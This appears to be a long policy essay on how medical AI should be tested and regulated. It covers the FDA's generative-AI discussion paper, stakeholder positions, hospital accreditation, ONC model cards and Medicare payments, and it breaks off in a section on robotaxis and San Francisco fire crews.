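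The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper with 26 questions, not guidance or policy. The agency states that the paper proposes no change in how it regulates these devices and sets no expectations for the evidence companies submit. The paper also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it describes.

Firm rules may be a long way off. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy by deciding individual applications.

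### Why nobody can test every conversation

Epic's first sepsis model took a fixed list of inputs and returned a single score, while a chatbot accepts whatever a patient types. Suppose only 20 facts about a patient with chest pain matter, and each is a yes or a no. They can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and a doctor who spent one minute checking the chatbot's advice on each combination would need almost nine working years.

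Real conversations vary far more than that. Patients describe the same pain in different words and mention the important symptom first or last. The chatbot may answer the same question differently when asked twice. The product can also change after the test if its maker rewrites its instructions or another company updates the language model inside it.

Medicine has long had to judge doctors without testing them on every patient they will meet. Examiners test a sample of cases, supervisors watch trainees at work, and the profession infers that the doctor will cope with the rest. The FDA drew on published proposals to treat AI the same way, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in the medical journal *JAMA*.

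### Two axes of risk

How much proof a device needs would depend on two things. One is how independently it acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence. Some software only informs, for example by giving a risk score for future heart disease. Some also directs, for example by urging a patient to seek emergency care. Some acts under a clinician's supervision, and some acts alone.

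The other axis is how much harm a wrong output would cause if someone relied on it. Software that prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because a mistake with the second can cause fatal bleeding.

Safety engineers will recognize the grid. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares it to the way ISO 14971 weighs likelihood against severity. The more independently software acts, the fewer people can catch its mistakes, so a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. But the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid requires, and Covington points out that it is unclear how the grid relates to the three risk classes in existing device law.

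### An emergency-care chatbot under the scheme

A chatbot that tells people whether their symptoms require a trip to the emergency department only gives information, but that information directs an action. A wrong "stay at home" could be fatal for someone with chest pain, so the chatbot ranks high on the consequences axis. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to each reply would not make the advice any less directive.

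Its position might be higher still because its users are patients. The FDA is considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, since patients may be less able to recognize a bad answer. A chat that starts with general facts about heartburn can also end with firm instructions, so the agency would look at whole conversations instead of single replies.

The first stage of testing is benchmarking, the counterpart of a board examination. The maker would run the finished chatbot, not just the language model inside it, through a large set of prepared cases. The FDA lists ten abilities to test and would choose those that suit the product. For this chatbot the main one is recognizing an emergency in time, but sending patients to hospital unnecessarily would also count as an error, because that does harm too. Other tests would check whether the chatbot asks useful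 follow-up questions, admits uncertainty, and gives the same advice when a patient rephrases. Human and AI graders alike would have to be independent of both the chatbot's maker and the language model's developer.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, corresponds to supervised practice. According to Innolitics, the FDA describes five methods in order of rigour, and most of them fit a chatbot awkwardly:

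- **Replaying real patients' messages** is cheap, but a stored message can't answer the chatbot's follow-up questions.
- **Shadow deployment** means running the chatbot alongside, say, a nurse's telephone line with its advice hidden. The nurse still asks the questions, so the test says little about how the chatbot would have run the conversation.
- **Trained actors** can answer anything, though they know which symptoms they are supposed to have.
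- **Clinicians' review of real cases** brings back the disagreements between experts that trouble every sepsis study.
- **A prospective study**, perhaps randomized, can show what patients do after reading the advice. It takes the most time and money.

The FDA says not every device would need a prospective study. But for a product this high on the grid, replayed messages alone would be weak evidence.

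### Compared with which doctor?

A device's test score means little without something to compare it with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options from the paper: a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or "a median clinician in practice". ATA Action, the telehealth industry's lobbying group, argued that the FDA should use a third, the care a patient would realistically get without the device. In rural and poor areas, the group says, this may be a six-month wait or no care at all (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

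The maker can set the chatbot to be cautious or relaxed. The invented figures below show how much this choice matters in a month when 10,000 people consult the chatbot and 200 of them have a real emergency.

| Who decides | Emergencies sent to hospital, of 200 | Others sent to hospital, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cautious setting | 190 | 1,960 |
| Chatbot, relaxed setting | 180 | 490 |
| Panel of doctors | 194 | 590 |
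| Median doctor | 182 | 780 |
| Patients on their own | 140 | 980 |

Neither setting catches as many emergencies as the panel. The cautious setting catches more than the median doctor but sends two and a half times as many people to hospital unnecessarily. The relaxed setting misses two more emergencies than the median doctor and causes far fewer unnecessary trips. It also catches more emergencies and causes fewer unnecessary trips than patients deciding for themselves.

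Even after the FDA picked a comparator, someone would still have to choose the setting. Moving from the relaxed setting to the cautious one catches 10 more emergencies but causes 1,470 more unnecessary visits, or 147 for each additional emergency caught. An examination can't determine whether that tradeoff is acceptable, because that is a policy question, like where to set the alert threshold in a sepsis model.

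ATA Action has a point about people who have no doctor. Refusing them a tool that is worse than a good physician but much better than guessing would leave them worse off. But a company can't sell the chatbot only to them. People who could have seen a doctor will use it too, and some of them will get worse care as a result. ATA Action's members also stand to gain from a lower standard.

Using the median clinician as the pass mark for software also has problems. Half of all clinicians do better than the median, and DHInsights notes that human clinicians face no strict limit on the number of mistakes they may make. A pass mark for software would have to specify how many mistakes are acceptable, which medicine has mostly left vague.

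### Less proof before sale, more afterwards

The paper's most contentious idea, which the FDA is considering, is to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmark at intervals, having clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watching for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, data or the underlying model change.

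Innolitics enthusiastically supports trading studies before sale for monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the product on one group of patients, and can cost enough to bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Monitoring, it says, continues after the product changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted. This is a serious argument, although the firm's clients would save money if the FDA accepted it.

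A hypothetical example suggests how much monitoring the trade would need. Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations before sale would have only about a 10% chance of including such a reply. If 100,000 people a month then use the product and clinicians read 1% of their conversations, or 1,000, the chance of finding a dangerous reply in any month is also about 10%. It would take about seven months to reach an even chance, and by then about 70 people would have received dangerous advice.

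Repeating the original benchmark would not help if it missed the fault the first time. A better plan would be to look for the people most likely to have come to harm, such as those who went to an emergency department within two days of the chatbot telling them to stay at home. That requires hospital records, which the chatbot's maker usually does not have.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. Earlier guidance allowed data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that freedom. She also thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers, while the proposals for testing before sale appear to fall within existing ones.

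A device company that uses another firm's language model may not know when its own product has changed, because it depends on that firm to announce updates. The FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which the developer would describe the model's design, training data and known failures, and promise notice of updates. The agency concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information.

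### What each group asked for

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and their advice conflicted. Physicians, hospitals, manufacturers and their lawyers mostly agree that riskier devices need more proof, but they disagree about who should produce it.

The American Medical Association called in October for risk-based oversight. In its earlier response to the federal government's 2025 plan for AI, it had described clinical experts as "uniquely qualified" to judge whether a tool is valid for its purpose and fits the standard of care. It wanted physicians to be full partners in setting standards and in monitoring products after sale.

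Yet provider groups commenting on the FDA's paper argued that developers are best equipped to evaluate generative AI devices and should be responsible for their safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This fits with the view that clinicians are the best judges only if clinicians decide what counts as good enough, while developers run the tests and are responsible for the results. Abbott's theory would predict much the same division of labour.

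Hospitals had addressed the monitoring question a year earlier. On September 30, 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) and a summary of that letter, the American Hospital Association asked for evaluation standards for vendors and developers that would apply after installation and vary with risk. According to 24x7, a trade magazine, it added that monitoring should not be "overly burdensome" and that small, rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff for it. The association suggested that federal agencies might together provide training, technical help and perhaps funding.

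In an earlier round of comments, after the FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2024, the manufacturers' trade group AdvaMed argued that existing controls before and after sale were sufficient for generative AI. The American College of Radiology disagreed and asked the FDA to update its procedures (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

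Neither the hospitals' position nor the manufacturers' accounts for harm that nobody reports. Existing controls require manufacturers to deal with complaints and known faults, but a chatbot that wrongly reassures patients may produce no complaint, because nobody connects a death at home with a conversation two days before. Finding such cases requires both the hospital's records and the manufacturer's logs, and each side has a reason to leave the expense to the other.

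The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the analogy itself. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but rejects "broad claims of generalized 'competency'". The Chamber wants tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care, and wants industry and standards bodies to help write those tests. It also opposes treating software as riskier merely because patients use it.

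The Chamber warns that if a small change in how the FDA describes a device leads to a much heavier burden, companies will design their products to avoid that description instead of reducing the risk. The emergency chatbot's maker, for example, might soften "go to hospital now" to "some people with these symptoms seek care", which would look less directive but be worse for a patient having a heart attack. The warning deserves attention even though the Chamber represents device makers and the developers of language models. However, its request to help set the standards would give those companies a say in how they are tested.

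Device lawyers were troubled more by the analogy's vocabulary than by the analogy itself. Lenz observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially verification and validation, two checks that device makers already perform. Verification shows that a product meets its specification, and validation shows that it serves its users' needs. She argues that the FDA skipped the earlier question of how a maker should write a specification for a product whose outputs vary. Without a specification, the maker has no basis for setting a pass mark.

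The table shows the main positions. The last column is partly inferred from the assumption that whoever has to run a test normally pays for it.

| Group | What it wants tested | Who should do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians and other providers | Validity for the stated use and fit with the standard of care | Developers, with clinicians as partners in setting standards | Developers |
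| Hospitals (2025 letter) | Performance after installation, in proportion to risk | Vendors and developers | Vendors, perhaps with public help for hospitals |
| Device makers (2025 comments) | What existing controls already cover | Manufacturers, under current FDA rules | Manufacturers, with no new duties |
| Business groups | Specific tasks in the intended use | Manufacturers, to standards written with industry | Manufacturers, in proportion to risk |
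| Device lawyers | Performance against criteria derived from the design | Manufacturers, through their quality systems | Manufacturers |

None of these positions gives the main testing job to someone with no stake in the result. However, the FDA is considering whether qualified third parties could support benchmarking, look after the test data or serve as expert reviewers, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). An outside examiner would deal with the conflict of interest but would still depend on fees.

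### A licence to practise or permission to sell?

In American law, states license the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates medical products. A doctor who passes the required examinations and training can apply for a licence to treat patients, while a company whose device passes FDA review gets permission to sell it. If the FDA judged a device the way states judge doctors, the device would not fit fully within either system.

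Even if the FDA found an AI system fully competent to prescribe blood pressure drugs, no state would have to let it do so. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law", which leaves the choice of prescribers largely to the states. A state could let the software prescribe, but it could not exempt the company from federal device law.

At the November 2024 meeting, the FDA's advisers debated whether accountability for generative AI devices lay with the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems that use them, RAPS reported. Some questioned whether the FDA should be involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine. The 2026 paper raised that question again. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, and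 fear confusion between regulators.

The state of Utah is testing AI prescription renewals in a pilot, which LaRocco and colleagues described. The pilot does not give AI a general licence to prescribe.

This system would be at the far end of the first axis of the FDA's grid because it acts alone. Its place on the second axis would depend on the drug and the patient. Renewing a cholesterol pill that someone has taken for years is usually safe, but renewing a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may not be. The system also does not seem to qualify for the exclusion for clinical decision support, because no professional checks each renewal. That suggests it needs to satisfy device law as well as Utah's requirements, though Covington notes that the discussion paper does not specify which generative AI functions count as devices.

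Utah allows the system to renew prescriptions, but that permission does not show how often it renews a drug that a careful doctor would have stopped. State medical boards are also used to judging one person at a time. If a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the board can suspend that doctor without affecting other doctors' patients. Suspending the software would cut off every patient who relies on it, which might make a board slower to act even though the same fault could affect all of them.

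ATA Action has proposed joint federal and state "sandboxes", supervised trials in which regulators relax some rules. In a case like Utah's, that would at least let both authorities see the same evidence. A more ambitious scheme, set out in a *JAMA* viewpoint summarized by Medical Dialogues, would license clinical AI and keep a public database of models that have been disciplined. Under it, developers would take responsibility for malpractice where a model acted with some independence on lower-risk tasks. Congress or the states would probably have to create such a licence, since neither the FDA nor a medical board issues anything like it today.

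### Do examinations built for people work for machines?

In some respects software is easier to examine than a person. A medical student takes an exam once or twice, on a few hundred questions, while a chatbot can take it ten thousand times, with every question reworded and the patient's age, dialect or order of symptoms changed. A doctor cannot treat the same patient again with no memory of the first attempt. A common exam would also let hospitals compare products directly, which they cannot yet do with the sepsis alerts from Epic and Bayesian Health.

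Supporters can also argue that medicine already accepts imperfect evidence of safety. Licensing examinations do not prove that a doctor is safe, and some doctors who pass them later harm patients. If society accepts a sample of questions and a period of supervision for doctors, it seems inconsistent to demand more from a machine that can be tested on a much larger sample.

One argument against testing AI like a doctor is that a high mark tells us less about how a model will handle cases the exam left out. We trust a doctor who passes partly because we know that people who pass have spent years with patients, and that someone who can manage a complicated heart attack will almost certainly recognize a simple one. A language model that manages the complicated case may still miss the simple one. In the test by Feier and colleagues, for example, a model with a very high average still failed at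 least one scenario completely.

The examination can also become less informative over time. Public questions and their answers may have been in a model's training data, a problem the FDA calls contamination. Questions also lose their value once nearly every model answers them correctly. Having an independent body keep the questions secret would help with contamination, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions were any good.

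A licence also works partly as a deterrent. A doctor who is unsure may ask a colleague, partly because a careless mistake could end their career. Software can't be deterred this way, so any deterrent has to act on the company that makes it. A fault in a widely used model can also affect far more patients than one doctor's bad habit, because it can occur on the same day in every hospital that uses the model.

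The objections seem stronger for a general medical assistant than for a product with a single use. For the emergency chatbot, the Chamber's task-specific test and the FDA's competency test might be almost identical, because the FDA also proposes to test each device for its intended use. The Chamber and the FDA would then disagree mostly about wording, though the wording matters if a company later advertises its chatbot as having passed the same kind of examination as a doctor.

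Even for a narrow product, an examination is better at ruling software out than at showing that it is safe. A chatbot that tells one in 20 patients with an obvious heart attack to stay at home has failed, and no further study is needed. If a chatbot handles 300 emergencies without a mistake, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, or up to two patients a month in a service that sees 200 emergencies. That estimate applies only to patients similar to those in the test.

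## How does a standard get settled when no profession can impose its own?

Even if the FDA decided to examine AI systems the way doctors are examined, somebody would still have to write the examination. Many of the tests that American hospitals now expect came from outside the FDA, from medical journals, private accreditors, a federal labelling rule, the hospitals that buy the software, and Medicare, which pays for much of its use.

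### Journals and their checklists

A journal can reject a paper that leaves out facts readers need to judge it. Researchers, statisticians and editors have listed those facts in checklists called reporting guidelines, three of which cover successive stages of testing medical AI.

TRIPOD+AI (2024), by Gary Collins, Karel Moons and colleagues, applies to studies that build or test a prediction model. Its 27 items include where the patients came from, how the researchers defined the outcome and what they did about missing data. DECIDE-AI (2022), by Baptiste Vasey and colleagues, covers a system's first use with real patients and requires researchers to report how staff used it and what errors occurred. CONSORT-AI (2020), by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues, adds 14 required items to the usual checklist for randomized trials, including which version of the software the researchers tested and how it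 handled poor or missing data.

If Epic had published a paper on its first sepsis model that met the TRIPOD+AI requirements, readers would have known that the company identified sepsis from billing codes, which is one likely reason why Michigan's figures were so much lower. But the checklist does not specify which definition to use, and it has no pass mark, so a paper can report an AUC of 0.63 and still satisfy every item.

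Authors follow these guidelines unevenly. Alexander Martindale and colleagues (2024, *Nature Communications*) checked 65 randomized trials of AI against CONSORT-AI. The median trial reported 90% of the items, but only ten trials mentioned using the guideline, and only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required it. Authors often left out the software version, which a hospital needs to tell whether the product on offer is the one tested in the trial.

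Studies of prediction models did much worse. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) examined 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019 and found that the median paper reported 39% of the items in the original TRIPOD checklist. Those papers came out before TRIPOD+AI, so they do not show how well authors follow that newer version.

This route gives statisticians and editors authority only over people who want to publish. Epic's performance figures for its first model circulated in confidential documents, so no editor could reject them. A company has little reason to publish unless a customer or regulator insists.

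### Who should accredit?

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is a private body that academic medical centres, including Duke, Stanford and the Mayo Clinic, set up with technology companies. Its members include Microsoft and Google. In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, people involved in the coalition proposed a national network of "assurance laboratories" to test AI models for hospitals. The authors included Suchi Saria, whose company sells a sepsis monitor, and officials from two federal agencies.

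Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that companies in the coalition could judge their competitors' products. In 2025 senior officials at the US health department argued that an industry-led body should not act as gatekeeper to the market. A start-up might have to pass a test that its largest competitors had helped write, and pay one of their partners to run it. A private coalition can also choose whom to consult and, unlike a federal agency, does not have to publish its proposed rules or consider public comments.

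The coalition's defenders can reply that its guidance is voluntary and that the government has not written an equivalent. They can add that most people who know how to test medical AI work for hospitals, universities and AI companies, so any competent body will have members with something to gain. The officials' objection seems strong against compulsory laboratories and weaker against advice that hospitals may ignore. Having no gatekeeper also favours large vendors. Epic's first sepsis model reached hundreds of hospitals without an independent test, largely because Epic already supplied their records software.

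In September 2025 the coalition published guidance with the Joint Commission, a non-profit organization that accredits most American hospitals. The guidance covers seven subjects:

- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- voluntary reporting of safety problems
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

A hospital can follow all of this and still have to decide for itself how many septic patients its alert may miss.

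By June 2026 the Joint Commission had turned to certification (Shroff, 2026, *2MM*). Its leaders say they designed the scheme for small rural clinics as well as major health systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*). The first organization to earn certification was Hackensack Meridian Health, a large New Jersey system that had spent years refining how it governs AI (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). A rural clinic without that history will be a better test of whether the scheme suits small providers too.

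The certificate is optional, so a hospital loses little by ignoring it. But Medicare accepts the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation as proof that a hospital meets its conditions for payment, so few hospitals could afford to refuse if the commission made AI governance part of that accreditation. The federal officials' objection would then be much stronger, because a private standard would be nearly compulsory without Congress or an agency having adopted it.

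Other accreditors have also started AI programs. URAC, which accredits many kinds of health organization, gave its first AI accreditations in August 2026 to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). On December 2, the American College of Radiology launched a program to evaluate how radiology facilities govern, install and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

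Abbott would recognize the radiologists' move as a claim to jurisdiction. They accept that AI will read scans, and claim the right to judge whether a department uses it properly. But a hospital could soon have one certificate for its AI in general and another for its AI in radiology, issued by bodies with different requirements. It could also choose whichever certificate is easiest to get.

AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to remain the only federal regulator of AI devices, and favours "consensus-based standards" over new schemes for third-party evaluation. One such standard, ISO 14971, leaves manufacturers to decide how much risk is acceptable, which may help explain why they like this approach.

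### A label for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic records software. Hospitals need certified software to earn their full Medicare payment increase each year, so companies such as Epic can hardly do without certification. This allowed ONC to demand information about sepsis alerts that the FDA had never reviewed.

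From January 2025, certified software that came with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them: who developed and paid for the tool, what it was for, when not to use it, what data it was trained and tested on, and whether it used demographic data. Vendors also had to explain how they had validated the tool and how well it performed. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label.

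The rule gave hospital staff information that Epic's customers had previously received only if the company volunteered it. But the information went only to users of the software, so a researcher or patient outside the hospital still had no right to see it. The rule also did not require vendors to use the same definition of sepsis or the same scoring method, so two accurate labels might not be comparable.

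ONC proposed dropping the model cards as part of a plan to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the office said the cards had not been shown to be clinically useful and cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the final rule, reports that a large majority of the public comments on the model cards opposed removing them.

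Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the final rule cuts 14 criteria instead of the 34 ONC proposed, but still removes the model cards completely. The rule also ends the requirement that vendors manage the risks of their predictive tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, gives the effective date as December 28, 2026, so the requirement stays in force for a few more weeks. The EHR Association (2026), the trade group for records vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, though its statement did not mention model cards.

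ONC gave three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is true but not decisive. A nurse with a patient in front of her has no time to read about training data, but some commenters replied that the cards were meant for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. Such a committee could read a card before buying the software and later compare the vendor's figures with its own.

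The government estimates that the rule's future savings are worth $1.55 billion today, or about $108 million a year, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the model cards cost.

The third reason is the weakest for sepsis. The FDA considers sepsis alerts to be devices, but vendors sold them for years without FDA review, and many other predictive tools fall outside device law. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether a tool uses characteristics such as race or sex, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. From December 28 hospitals will still have this duty, but they will have to ask the vendor whether a tool uses these characteristics, which the model card used to show.

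### Testing by the buyer

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into their purchase contracts and to demand them again with every update. A buyer can also insist on local validation, a test of the model on the hospital's own patients, before paying for it or switching it on. Neither step needs a new law, and local validation can show a hospital which alert threshold suits its patients, which no national standard can do.

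Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Health Affairs*, used a 2023 survey of 2,425 American hospitals to find out how many test the predictive models they use. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, most often from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthy finances, belonged to a larger system or built their own models.

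According to a federal summary of the following year's survey, 71% of hospitals were using predictive AI. Roughly four in five of these reported checking it for accuracy, and three in four for bias. Hospitals were describing their own conduct, and a "check" could mean anything from a full study to a glance at the vendor's dashboard, so the apparent progress is hard to judge.

Besides having little money, a small hospital has too few patients to measure precisely how well an alert works. Suppose it admits 1,500 patients a year, 45 of whom have sepsis, and its sepsis alert flags 36 of them. The measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 92%. Even after a year of careful work, the hospital can't tell a mediocre alert from an excellent one. If nine of the septic patients belong to a minority group, a test for bias would detect only a very large difference.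 A health system with 1,800 septic patients a year could measure sensitivity to within about two percentage points.

Small hospitals could pool their data if they agreed on a definition of sepsis and somebody paid for the analysis. They could also rely on a larger hospital's results, but in the nine-hospital study of Epic's first model, the model's performance depended on the mix of patients, so a teaching hospital's figures may be a poor guide for a rural one.

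Buyers also differ in how much they can demand, and Medicare has unusual power. It hired six AI vendors for a pilot called WISeR, in which software helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of the six over problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised the approval rate to 84%.

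Nonalgorithmic reports that these facts became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. A hospital that finds similar faults in a sepsis alert may cancel the contract and publish nothing, leaving the next buyer to discover the faults again.

### What Medicare pays extra for

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed amount for most inpatient stays, based mainly on the diagnosis and how ill the patient is. A hospital that adds an expensive new tool normally gets no more money for it. To avoid discouraging new technology, Medicare makes temporary add-on payments for a product if it is new, it is a substantial clinical improvement on existing care, and the standard payment is too low to cover cases that use it.

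The third criterion is close to the proof that clinicians ask for, though it is more flexible than a demand for fewer deaths. In 2020 Medicare approved an add-on payment of up to $1,040 a case for Viz LVO, software that checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a stroke specialist. The evidence included faster treatment, which matters a great deal in a stroke.

Medicare had already created an exception in 2019 for products with the FDA's Breakthrough designation. The FDA grants this label during development to devices that may treat or diagnose a serious condition more effectively. Makers of these devices did not have to show Medicare a substantial clinical improvement. In practice they needed FDA authorization and evidence of high costs, so Medicare was paying extra for a possible improvement that nobody had yet tested.

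Most of the 2026 applicants tried this easier route. The *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary* counts 32 applications under it for payments starting in October. Seven lacked the necessary FDA approval and three applicants withdrew, which left 22.

Bayesian Health was seeking a payment in the same round. Medical Device Network reported that the company had a Breakthrough designation for its sepsis monitor and expected an answer in early August. Medicare requires FDA authorization by May 1 for payments that begin in October, and the FDA cleared the monitor on April 30. Medicare issued its decisions on July 31 and approved 19 new technologies, according to the National Law Review. Whether or not the monitor was one of them, its designation meant the company could qualify without proving to Medicare that the monitor improved patients' outcomes.

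That exception ends with applications for 2028, when every product will have to meet all three criteria, whatever its FDA designation (McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*). The American College of Cardiology and others objected (ACC's *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule*, 2026). Their members' patients could wait longer for useful devices, because evidence of better outcomes takes years to collect and a small company may run out of money first. But patients also lose when hospitals have a financial reason to choose a device that does not help them, and the change at least makes companies provide the evidence that FDA clearance does not require.

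A sepsis company applying under the new rule would probably rely on a study like the one of TREWS, so Medicare would have to decide whether a comparison of fast and slow responses is enough proof. Medical Device Network reported that the TREWS study had secured the monitor's clearance, but the FDA's public summary relies on a different study, which did not measure deaths.

The add-on suits software badly in other ways. Suppose a hospital pays $400,000 a year for a sepsis alert and uses it for 800 eligible patients, or $500 each. For a hospital with 200 eligible patients, the same fee would come to $2,000 each. Medicare's officials acknowledge that such subscriptions make the cost per case hard to determine. The payment is generally 65% of the cost per case or 65% of the hospital's loss on the stay, whichever is less. The first hospital would receive $195 for a stay on which it lost $300,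 and no add-on for a stay without a loss.

The obstacle is greater for outpatients. One of Medicare's extra payments could not cover a sepsis alert because, as AdvaMed (2026) complains, it is only for devices that touch human tissue and that a surgeon implants or a clinician applies to a wound.

The add-on payment also does not always reward the best evidence. The qSOFA alert that reduced deaths in the Saudi trial uses a rule that is free to any hospital. No company has a reason to seek the payment for it, and it would cost too little to qualify.

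Medicare can instead pay for results and let hospitals choose how to achieve them. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, announced in its fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) that penalties for excess readmissions will also cover sepsis patients from fiscal year 2030. A hospital could respond with AI, a simple rule or more nurses. But readmission is a crude measure of sepsis care, partly because patients who die in hospital never count as readmitted.

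### Why agreement on paper is not enough

The routes differ in how quickly they work and whom they can compel.

| Route | Speed | Openness | Enforceability | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals | Years to write a guideline and change authors' habits | Anyone can read the guideline; experts write it | Weak, since few journals insist | Hospitals whose vendors publish nothing |
| Accreditation | About nine months from joint guidance to certification | Members and accreditors control the drafting | Weak while certification is optional | Small companies and clinics with little say |
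| Disclosure rule | About a year to take effect, and repeal within two more | Public comments; facts shown only to users | Strong until repeal | Patients and outside researchers |
| Local validation | Months for a large hospital | Results often stay private | Strong if the buyer can walk away | Small hospitals with few cases |
| Medicare add-on | One decision a year | Public rules and comments | Strong, through money | Cheap or free tools |

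In their review *A World of Standards but Not a Standard World* (2010), the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein explain why none of these routes is likely to end the argument. They distinguish four kinds of standard. Design standards specify what a tool must be like, terminological standards fix what words mean, performance standards set a result to achieve, and procedural standards set out steps to follow.

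Most of the requirements in the table are procedural, such as reporting a definition, forming a committee, monitoring a model or disclosing its training data. Competing professions can accept such rules fairly easily because each keeps its own view of what counts as safe. A performance standard, such as a minimum sensitivity of 80%, would force them to choose between missed cases and false alarms. It would also need a terminological standard first, because the same alert scores differently under different definitions of sepsis.

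Timmermans and Epstein also stress that people adapt a standard to their own circumstances when they put it into practice. Staff work around or ignore a rule that is too rigid, while a rule that is too loose lets everyone claim to comply without changing what they do. The drafters therefore leave some decisions to the people who will use the standard, and the original disagreement often comes up again when those people make them.

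Moving a dispute can still be useful. Once hospitals knew how Epic defined sepsis, they could argue about whether billing codes were a sensible target, instead of only about whether to believe the company's AUC. That question was narrower, and clinicians had evidence to offer on it. But moving a dispute can also give the decision to people with less power. When ONC repealed the model card requirement, it left each hospital to negotiate with its vendor, and a rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

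An inspector can confirm that a certified hospital's committee reviews the sepsis alert every three months, but the committee's doctors, nurses and data scientists still have to decide how many false alarms would justify switching it off.

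## Does the same contest appear outside medicine?

Driverless cars and legal research tools have led to similar disputes. Firefighters, police officers and construction crews are in the clinicians' position with driverless cars, which they encounter without having chosen them. With legal research tools, it is the lawyers and judges who have to rely on what the software writes.

### Fire crews and robotaxis in San Francisco

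In August 2023, Waymo and Cruise were running driverless cars in San Francisco. They could already carry passengers at any hour but needed permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for all those rides. The city's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told the commission on August 7 that the cars were "still not ready for prime time", according to Transport Topics' *Cruise, Waymo Face Pivotal Vote in San Francisco*.

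Nicholson cited 55 written reports that year of driverless cars interfering with emergency work. Slides from the hearing, City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), list cars stopping in the path of crews on their way to an emergency, blocking fire stations, driving into scenes where crews were working, and hitting or nearly hitting staff and equipment.

Cruise said that its cars had driven more than 3 million driverless miles, which makes 55 incidents look rare. Nicholson answered in KTVU's *Calls mount for California to hit brakes on driverless vehicles*, "Well, if it's your family, it's a lot." No true rate was available, because the companies did not disclose how often their cars impeded emergency crews and the fire department could count only the incidents its staff had time to write up.

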